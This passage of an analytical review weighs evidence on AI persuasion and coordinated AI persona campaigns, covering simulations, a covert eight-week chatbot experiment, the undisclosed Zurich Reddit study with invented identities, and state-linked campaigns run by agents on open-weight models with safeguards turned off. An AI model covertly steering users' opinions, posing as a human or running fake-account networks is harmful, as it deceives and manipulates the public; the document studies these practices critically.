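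The formula also rules out reactance when its settings are positive, because a civilian then never moves away from the side a post supports. It does not include the number of accounts, so five different posts by one account have the same effect as five equally persuasive posts by five equally trusted accounts. IO Factory in this form therefore cannot test whether a crowd of personas has more influence than a single persona.

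Compared with the runs without a campaign, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336 points, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 and support for eating insects rose by 0.132. All three differences are statistically significant, meaning the program produces them reliably. Olejnik and Schroeder say the results are not estimates of real-world persuasion.

The reported "polarization", which here means how widely the civilians' numbers are spread, was about 5% higher with the campaign that promoted Russia and insects, and 22% higher with the campaign against public institutions. Part of this increase may come from the formula, which moves civilians who trust the campaign's accounts and leaves those who distrust them almost where they were.

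IO Factory is more useful for tracing how a campaign's posts reach people. It records separately whether an agent wrote a post, whether the post appeared in a civilian's feed, and whether the civilian's belief changed as a result. In the main runs, about half the civilians had some recorded interaction with a campaign account. Researchers could alter the feed's rules and measure how that share changes, but it doesn't predict the share on a real platform.

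### Simulated people compared with real ones

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) compares simulated audiences with real people. In the study, 391 people in Britain gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, they then read three Reddit comments, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using the same comments and the participant's initial opinion, demographic details and personality scores.

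On average, the comments moved people slightly towards more balanced positions. This is mild evidence against the idea that reading other people's comments generally makes opinions more extreme. However, every set of comments was either mixed or fairly neutral, so nobody saw comments that all took the same side.

Five of the six models showed no significant bias towards one side, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that test. For individual participants, the models were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Most models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. The simulated participants also changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. A simulated campaign might therefore seem to shift many people's opinions slightly when a real one would change a few people's opinions considerably and most people's not at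 all.

The models were no better than chance at predicting which comments a participant would find convincing. Real participants often disagreed about which comments were convincing, whereas each model's predictions tended to favour the same comments whichever participant it was simulating. An operator, or a researcher studying one, could learn little from such a simulation about which messages would persuade which people.

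The wording of the question also affected some models more than people. When participants read that everyone should receive a basic income, their support fell by 0.43 points on average, and when they read that there should be no basic income, it fell by 0.36. Support from Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.54 points with the first wording and hardly changed with the second.

All six models failed when they had to guess participants' initial opinions from other details about them and then update those guesses. This is a concern for longer simulations, where every round after the first starts from opinions the models produced. Pohl and colleagues expect the errors to build up, and call this simulation drift. They tested only one step, so how quickly it happens is unknown.

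In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people in the United States discussing controversial topics in groups of four, and had language models play the same people. The simulated groups converged much more than the real ones. Training the models on some of the human conversations reduced the gap, but the models still did not change their opinions quite as people did. In a simulated network, a synthetic consensus might therefore appear to win over an audience that would have agreed anyway. The models' tendency to converge could also hide a split that would develop among people.

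### Which links of the chain simulations can test

Of the five claims behind the worry about coordinated AI personas, simulations can directly test most of the first, which is that one operator can coordinate several personas on the same side. The USC study is good evidence for this claim, but only human readers can judge whether the personas are plausible.

The second claim is that people encounter enough personas to perceive a group. Researchers can use simulations to compare feeds or tactics, but not to predict how many personas people would encounter on a real platform. In the USC simulation, for example, a fifth of the accounts belonged to the campaign, and the platform had no moderators to remove them.

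For the claims about added influence, polarisation and lasting effects, simulations mainly help researchers design better experiments with people. Usman and Williamson's design would suit such experiments, especially with a further condition in which all four accounts appear in the same feed. Nasim and Fay continue their simulations after the campaigns have run out of messages, and experiments with people could do the same to check whether opinions drift back. Simulated campaigns can also provide test data for detection systems.

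A simulated audience would be more credible on these questions if it first reproduced results from real people that its designers had not used to build it. One result it could be tested on is the difference between one agent and three in the Singapore experiment, once another team has confirmed that difference with a larger sample.

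## Field experiments with people in ordinary online use

Because paid participants are more attentive than most people online, some teams have studied AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday internet use. The experiments described here mostly tested one AI voice at a time. They show how much one voice can achieve and how hard it is to get people's attention, but not what a crowd of personas adds.

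### One chatbot and a willing listener

The usual benchmark comes from experiments in which people agree to discuss a set topic. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. A language model argued for one side of a political issue in a chat that lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

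A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points (52%). By these figures, the written messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. For personas in a forum, 7 points is probably the better estimate, because most readers never reply to a comment.

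The models were most persuasive when the team told them to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people another 4.6 points beyond that. Ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points in total.

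The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A persona posing as a human in a forum faces a similar limit, because long, instant replies would look suspicious. An operator could avoid this by dividing the claims among several accounts that each post at a human pace. That would be a reason to use many personas even if their apparent agreement persuaded nobody. This is consistent with the simulation by Usman and Williamson, in which four accounts had no general advantage over one when they sent the same total number of messages.

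Even strong effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

AI also compares well with ordinary campaigning, as long as people take part in the conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Chatting with an AI that argued in favour raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of up to a minute. But the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so people who chatted also got more material than those who watched the video.

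### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when the listener has not agreed to discuss anything in particular. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built a chatbot platform much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for the next eight weeks, from August to late September 2026:

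- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, which means regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The covert chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. All participants could choose their own topics, though the team paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations.

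| | Effect in standard deviations | Movement on a five-point scale | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks with the covert chatbot | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny compared with ordinary differences of opinion. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.069. The effect is significant only in a one-sided test, though the team had planned that test in advance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect.

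Velez and his colleagues chose a subject that favoured the chatbot. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and it comes up easily in conversations about work and money. On the platform, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. A chatbot instructed to argue covertly about abortion would have had far fewer opportunities, and its users would have been harder to persuade.

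### Assigned and delivered exposure

The figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including those who never saw its arguments. It measures assigned exposure, which is what an operator gets by switching the instruction on, rather than delivered exposure, which is what people encountered. Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, and 44% had one in which it argued the assigned side.

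After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The team then added an economic news story and some suggested economic questions to the platform for all participants, after which the share rose to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

To estimate the effect on people who did meet an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people reached. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points:

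effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never met an argument, which seems reasonable.

Some people in the covert conversations never saw an argument, but that explains only part of the difference between covert and overt persuasion. If the 36% who did see one had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation (0.51), the average effect would have been about 0.18. That is five times the measured effect, so the arguments people did see must also have been weak. The median covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the median overt one. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the arguments saw more than twice as many as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

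Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the team measured its effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks before. The team planned a follow-up survey but did not run it, so it is unknown how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted. If it had faded as fast as in the benchmark by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 0.14 would have remained after a month, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten times.

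Secrecy itself does not seem to have been the obstacle, since a chatbot with a hidden agenda can evidently shift opinions once people are discussing the subject. In a pilot on the same platform, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey, about nine weeks after the pilot ended.

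### What carries over to a crowd of personas

Personas, like chatbots, compete for limited attention. Suppose a group of personas moved everyone it reached by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as the overt conversation did, but reached only one forum member in ten. The average effect on the forum would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost the same as that of the covert chatbot. Counts of accounts or posts measure assigned exposure at best, so researchers can't infer much about influence from them unless they also know who read the posts.

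The comparison fails in other ways too. The chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Personas can start a thread on any subject, and everyone who opens it can read what they wrote. But a forum reader can scroll past a post, while someone who has asked a chatbot a question is waiting for the answer. Participants also had four weeks to get used to the platform before the covert arguments began, and their trust in it had risen slightly by then.

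The most important difference is that the study had only one chatbot, which could not make a view look popular. The small effect is therefore evidence about slipping arguments into everyday conversations, not about synthetic consensus. A crowd of chatbots could add the social pressure that some participants described in the Singapore experiment, or it could make people suspicious sooner.

Even with a single, restrained chatbot, people in the covert group agreed slightly more than users of the ordinary version that the platform was trying to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Both differences were about 0.13 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This matters more to a company that depends on returning customers than to an operator with disposable accounts, although every post the operator makes gives readers another chance to notice the pattern.

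Participants had consented to the study and knew they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made some wary. Velez and colleagues also warn that a company could get larger effects than they did by training a model specifically to persuade or by letting it argue more forcefully.

### Undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so an AI account can offer counterarguments without waiting for an opening. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on the forum without telling its members. They never published a finished paper, but their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method and results.

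For each post in the study, language models drafted several replies, another model picked the best one, and a researcher checked it before one of the team's accounts posted it. The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive one of three types of reply. The generic type used only the text of the post. The personalised type also used guesses a model had made about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The third type came from a model trained on comments that had changed someone's mind on the forum.

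In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms of service. The accounts claimed to be, among others, a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad.

The draft reports comments on 1,061 posts, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments. The accounts may also have answered replies, although the draft describes only one comment per post.

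The researchers measured success by deltas, the symbols that members award to comments that have changed their view. They analysed 478 posts after excluding those that their authors had deleted.

| Comments by | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

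The draft presents the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people, but the comparison with human members was not randomised. People choose which threads to join, and many comment casually. The AI replied soon after a post appeared, and only to posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge. The researchers say the result held when they adjusted for response time. They also report that the personalised version did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders, so casual comments cannot explain all of the difference.

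*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, criticises the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum awards deltas. The deleted posts are a serious gap because they made up 55% of the original sample. If the three groups were of similar size, the AI won about 70 deltas. Even if it had won none on the deleted posts, its success rate over all 1,061 posts would have been about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. The number of deltas could therefore be badly inflated without reversing the result.

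A delta is a weaker measure of opinion change than a survey before and after. Someone may award one for a good point on a side issue, or out of courtesy, and nobody checked what the posters believed a month later. People who post on this forum have also said they are open to changing their minds. These results are therefore closer to those from the paid conversations than to those from the covert chatbot, at least in how much attention the AI received.

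The comparison among the three AI versions was randomised, so it is more reliable. Personal details made almost no difference, which agrees with the small effect in the benchmark. The model trained on winning comments did worse than the other two, so imitating the forum's style did not help.

The researchers add that no member ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is good evidence that single AI personas can pass for human in a busy forum. The researchers also suggest that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit had removed some of the experiment's accounts, so the platform had noticed something, even if it did not know about the experiment.

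### Whether the Zurich personas acted as a group

The accounts had one operator and appeared to be separate people, but neither the researchers' nor the moderators' statements indicate that they supported one another. The design called for a single comment on each post, and the accounts argued against whatever the post's author believed, so one might defend a policy in one thread while another attacked it elsewhere. It is unclear from the draft whether two accounts ever appeared in the same thread.

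The experiment therefore did not test synthetic consensus, because a person who awarded a delta had been persuaded by one apparent stranger rather than an apparent majority. To find out whether a group would have been more persuasive, the researchers would have had to assign some posts to one account and others to several, with the same total amount of text, which would have made the deception considerably worse.

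### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had run for months, and the moderators told the forum in late April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the researchers' message to the moderators, in which they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and they said they had checked every comment for harm.

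The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that nobody had come to the forum to be experimented on. They also said that the researchers had planned to use arguments based on values but switched to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission. They cited OpenAI as a better model, which had tested its own systems on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Such tests deceive nobody, but they cannot show how people posting live would respond.

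The university first told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and did not justify suppressing the findings. A spokesperson later told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

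Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also apologised for the discomfort they had caused and permanently stopped using the data.

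Part of the disagreement is about who can be harmed. The university considered risks to individuals, such as trauma. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, told Retraction Watch's readers in a Bluesky post that the experiment had damaged the forum, because its members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. A forum for changing one's mind depends on that trust more than most forums do, and checking each comment for harmful content could not have protected it.

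The invented identities are the hardest part to defend. The researchers could have tested undisclosed AI arguments without having the AI pose as a rape survivor. Readers are right to give weight to a survivor's account of rape, and this one was false. The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret, because users may have awarded some deltas for the invented experience rather than the argument. 404 Media reports that the AI's instructions for profiling users stated that those users had given informed consent, which they had not.

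As one alternative, Velez and colleagues asked people to consent to a study that might include persuasive material, without saying what the material would be about. Participants recruited this way may be warier than usual, and few people volunteer. The team invited nearly five million voters and enrolled 4,423.

### Awards from people and bots

Operators can also use personas to reward people instead of arguing with them. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small reward changes what Reddit users do. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they chose 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 forums on subjects such as personal finance and books. They randomly assigned each post or comment to one of nine conditions, with 263 to 275 per condition.

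In eight of the conditions, the author received an award worth a dollar and a short message from an account that either looked human or was openly a bot. The message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. In the ninth condition, the author received nothing.

The researchers compared each user's activity in the 12 hours after the award with activity before it. None of the awards significantly increased how often people posted or how much they wrote, compared with users who received nothing. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to reduce both the number of contributions (p = 0.027) and their total length (p = 0.009), but the team reported these p-values without its planned correction for multiple tests. Correcting only for the eight comparisons with the control group would require a p-value below about 0.006, so the apparent reductions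 may be due to chance.

Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the human-looking account than to the bot, and less likely to reply when the message mentioned a lottery. This suggests they noticed who had sent the award and why. Posing as human may therefore help an operator start a conversation, even if the award has no other effect.

Oda and colleagues measured behaviour rather than opinion, and each person received one award from one account. A hundred likes from a hundred personas might have a different effect, especially on onlookers who take them as a sign of popularity. The team considered adding public comments by GPT-4, which might have influenced onlookers, but dropped the idea because the comments were too generic and repetitive. The Zurich researchers had evidently solved that problem by using several models and having a researcher check the results.

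This experiment also went ahead without the users' consent. The London School of Economics had approved it, and the team avoided sensitive subjects. The team plans to describe the study and list its accounts in a public Reddit post. The deception was much milder than in the Zurich experiment, but the accounts looked human when they were automated, and their praise did not reflect what the users had written.

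### Varying the number of accounts

None of these field experiments varied how many AI accounts a person met, so they don't show whether several personas are more persuasive than one. Researchers could test this without repeating the Zurich deception by running a discussion platform for volunteers who agree in advance that some accounts might be AI. A random half would meet one persona and the rest several, but both groups would see the same number of persona messages. The platform could record which posts appeared on each person's screen, and a survey weeks later could measure how much of any effect remained.

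Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose one persona moves opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, as the covert chatbot did, and a group of personas moves it twice as much. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 5,600 people to complete the study, even if they measured opinion as precisely as Velez and colleagues did. The main comparison by Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people.

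## Documented influence campaigns that used AI personas

Some operators have already used large numbers of AI personas on real platforms. Unlike researchers, they have no reason to keep a control group, so outsiders can learn a good deal about how these campaigns work but very little about whether they change anyone's mind.

### What investigators can observe

An AI company can read the prompts operators type into its models, including drafts of reports to their superiors. A social platform can see accounts, posts, followers and reactions, but not the prompts. When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no AI company sees the prompts, and outsiders have to rely on the posts or on intelligence sources.

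None of these investigators can observe opinions. A like shows only that an account reacted, and the account may itself be fake. Low engagement is also hard to interpret, because a synthetic consensus, if it works, may mainly influence people who read a row of agreeing comments without reacting, which leaves no public trace. Operators' own reports are weak evidence of success because operators want to impress a client or a superior.

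OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. A Category 2 campaign is active on several platforms, but there is little sign that real people have picked it up. By Category 4 the material has reached the news media, and by Category 5 prominent people have passed it on. The scale doesn't measure persuasion, so even a Category 5 campaign may not have changed anyone's mind.

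Five questions make it easier to compare campaigns:

- Automation: which parts of the work did AI do?
- Coordination: did the voices serve one objective, and did readers see them together?
- Reach: how many real people had the material in front of them?
- Engagement: how many people reacted to it?
- Measured effect: did opinions or behaviour change, compared with those of similar people who had less exposure?

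### Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter

The best evidence on the last question comes from a campaign run by people, not AI. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They counted users as exposed to a post if it appeared in their feed, whether or not they read it.

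An estimated 32 million or more American users were potentially exposed to the operation in the eight months before the election. But in the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Even that average is misleading, because most people had no Russian posts in their feeds in a typical week. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. The feeds contained 786,634 posts from foreign campaigns, about 86% of them Russian. By these figures, over the whole period about 15 people had roughly 32,000 Russian posts each in their feeds, while the least exposed 90% had about ten each.

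The exposure was also concentrated among people who needed little persuading. The operation favoured the Republican candidate, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. One per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds, so counting the accounts would greatly overstate how many of them people encountered.

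Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their polarisation or their votes. This is good evidence against a large effect on the electorate, but weaker evidence about heavy exposure, because so few people experienced it. A simple comparison of the 15 most exposed people with everyone else would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is twice the immediate effect of the open conversation about basic income in the eight-week chatbot study. Exposure was also not random, and the study covered only Twitter.

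New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics adds that the operation may still have had other consequences. In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues also decline to call it a complete failure, because the agency wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust as well as win votes. They think the operation was held back partly by factors such as the cost and speed of human labour, and that AI could remove these limits. But cheaper posts alone would not have reached the 90% of users who saw almost none.

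### From writing posts to directing accounts

In many documented cases, operators used AI to do familiar work faster. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. They also cite a report on a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X. The survey result suggests that AI can make propaganda cheaper to produce without making it less believable, but not that AI makes it more persuasive.

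*Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Its operators used Anthropic's model Claude to write comments and to decide whether a persona should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but Anthropic thought the operators cared more about a lasting presence than about attention. If so, the lack of viral posts is weak evidence that the campaigns failed, though Anthropic had no measurements of whether they changed opinions.

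The same year, OpenAI described a network it called High Five, which posted thousands of comments about Philippine politics on TikTok and Facebook. Most of the comments OpenAI found had received no replies, likes or shares, and the rest had received only single-digit numbers. On TikTok, the comments clustered around five channels that the operation ran, so its fake commenters were mostly praising its own videos. This is among the clearest documented attempts to fake consensus, but OpenAI saw little sign that real people had joined in and rated it Category 2.

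Operators have also tried to exploit existing disputes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. One group produced comments and images blaming new data centres for higher electricity bills. Many real critics make the same complaint, so nobody could attribute a shift in opinion against data centres to the campaign without knowing who had seen its posts.

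OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reports that some accounts used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI considered this tactic new. The aim was to reward one real person, whose followers might never encounter the personas.

### False experts and journalists

In some of the campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026, operators invented experts and institutions instead of crowds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns of this type.

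In the first campaign, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, Russian operators ran a supposed research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center. They appear to have controlled it through an invented person named Mia Clark. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the work seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The researchers seem to have written much of what the centre published themselves.

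The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, although they also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The campaign reached that level through a front organisation, real employees and forgeries, and large groups of AI personas appear to have contributed little.

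OpenAI also warned that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. The rating therefore depends on what investigators could confirm, such as press coverage that matched the operators' reports, although a matching story does not prove that the operators caused it.

The second campaign, Bogus Bylines, allows a comparison of two methods because the same Iranian operators used both. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve the journalists' articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

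| | Articles by invented journalists | Comments on social media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Not known |
| Engagement | Not known | Few likes, views or replies |
| OpenAI's rating | Category 4 | Category 2 |

The articles apparently reached more people than the comments, but this was not a fair test of the two methods, because an outlet brings its own audience and reputation, and an article has more room for argument than a comment. The size of an outlet's following also doesn't show how many people read a particular article. Not every article was reviewed by an editor before publication, since one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts in advance.

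The seven journalists were coordinated AI personas, but people still directed most of the work, which puts the campaign on the second of the four levels that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Readers may not have perceived a group, since someone who read one article would not have known that six other writers took the same line.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations over two and a half years, and it finds that those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This difference may partly reflect what is easier to find, because articles stay online under a byline while comments are scattered and often deleted. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that a campaign becomes dangerous mainly by adding more personas.

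OpenAI found that both October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, though AI made some of the work easier. This finding may reflect the limits of what its investigators could see, since an operator who wanted a model to run accounts without supervision would have good reason to avoid a company that could read the prompts.

### Campaigns run by agents on open-weight models

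*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation from September 2026, cites American officials and security researchers on campaigns from Iran, China and two groups in Israel. The operators had built agents on Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards turned off. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts about politics and current events.

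Officials described this as one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Yet the people who knew about the campaigns called them crude.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the *Times* article, reports that officials and researchers concluded that states were behind the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and traced the Israeli ones to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, shared popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

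The follower count is the most concrete sign of reach in any of the four campaigns, but it doesn't show how many people saw the posts. One person may follow several of the accounts, and some followers may be fake. Posts can also reach people who follow none of the accounts, as Russian posts did in 2016, when retweets accounted for most of the exposure.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group, ran one of the Israeli campaigns. An American security official told the *Times* that IntelEye's AI agents had created thousands of accounts and answered posts about Israel's coming election. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek told the *Times* that the company had instead bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents running on the open-weight model DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts had worked.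 Sellek called the project defensive research, denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns, and said the agents' comments had not boosted engagement much.

The two versions differ on who created the accounts, a stage that officials said agents had handled. If IntelEye bought its accounts, people completed that stage before its agents took over. In both versions, agents controlled the accounts once they were running. Sellek admitted this while denying any wish to influence people, so the admission is probably the strongest evidence of automation in the investigation. The claim that the agents achieved little is less reliable, because a company accused of manipulating an election has good reason to play down the results.

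Meta gave some support to the officials' account in an August report, which called operators' experiments with AI a "technically significant development" and described systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". Meta named Iranian and Israeli campaigns among those that used AI but gave no details, so outsiders cannot check how autonomous the agents were.

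### Whether these campaigns were swarms

The *Times* published its investigation on 18 September. In October, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They do not mention the campaigns in the *Times* when discussing swarms. The two sources appear to disagree about whether autonomous campaigns already exist because they use different definitions.

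The *Times* considers a campaign autonomous if agents carry it out with very little human help. Schroeder and colleagues also expect the agents to respond to events and organise their work collectively. The table compares Schroeder and colleagues' five properties with what officials, Meta and IntelEye have made public.

| Property of a swarm | Published evidence from the campaigns |
| --- | --- |
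| Multiplicity | Hundreds of agents; about 1,000 working accounts in IntelEye's case |
| Coordination | Agents coordinated messages, according to American officials |
| Persistence | Iranian accounts ran for months, but it is unclear whether the agents remembered earlier exchanges |
| Adaptation | Meta describes systems that can adapt content, without examples of agents changing tactics after a response |
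| Collective agency | No description of agents dividing up tasks or shifting effort among themselves |

The campaigns clearly involved many coordinated accounts. They may have reached the third level of the ladder, adaptive multi-agent campaigning, but there is little published evidence that they adapted and none that they reached the highest level.

People could also disagree about what "at scale" means. A thousand working accounts is a lot for a research project but not for platforms with billions of users. Schroeder and colleagues do not give a threshold, so a reader could accept everything in the *Times* article and still agree with them.

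The two also rely on different standards of evidence. Officials who spoke anonymously may have seen intelligence that they can't publish. Researchers who want clear evidence need something they can inspect, such as records of what each agent did, when a person intervened and how the agents reacted to readers. Neither the *Times* nor Meta has released such records. So the officials' account could be correct and still not settle the question for Schroeder and colleagues.

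Agents probably now run substantial parts of real campaigns, and perhaps whole campaigns after the initial set-up, but adaptive swarms remain undocumented. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations of people and AI to come first. People seem to have done less in these campaigns than that suggests, although they still chose the aims and the models and, in IntelEye's case, bought the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues also wrote that the use of small open-weight models on ordinary hardware in coordinated real campaigns remained untested. That may still be true of small models, since the reports do not give the models' size, but it is no longer true of open-weight models in general.

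### Campaigns that took both sides

Most of these operators promoted one side, but IntelEye's agents posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. An operator might do this to deepen a division, to attract attention from every camp or, as the company claims, to test what agents can do. The posts alone cannot establish the motive.

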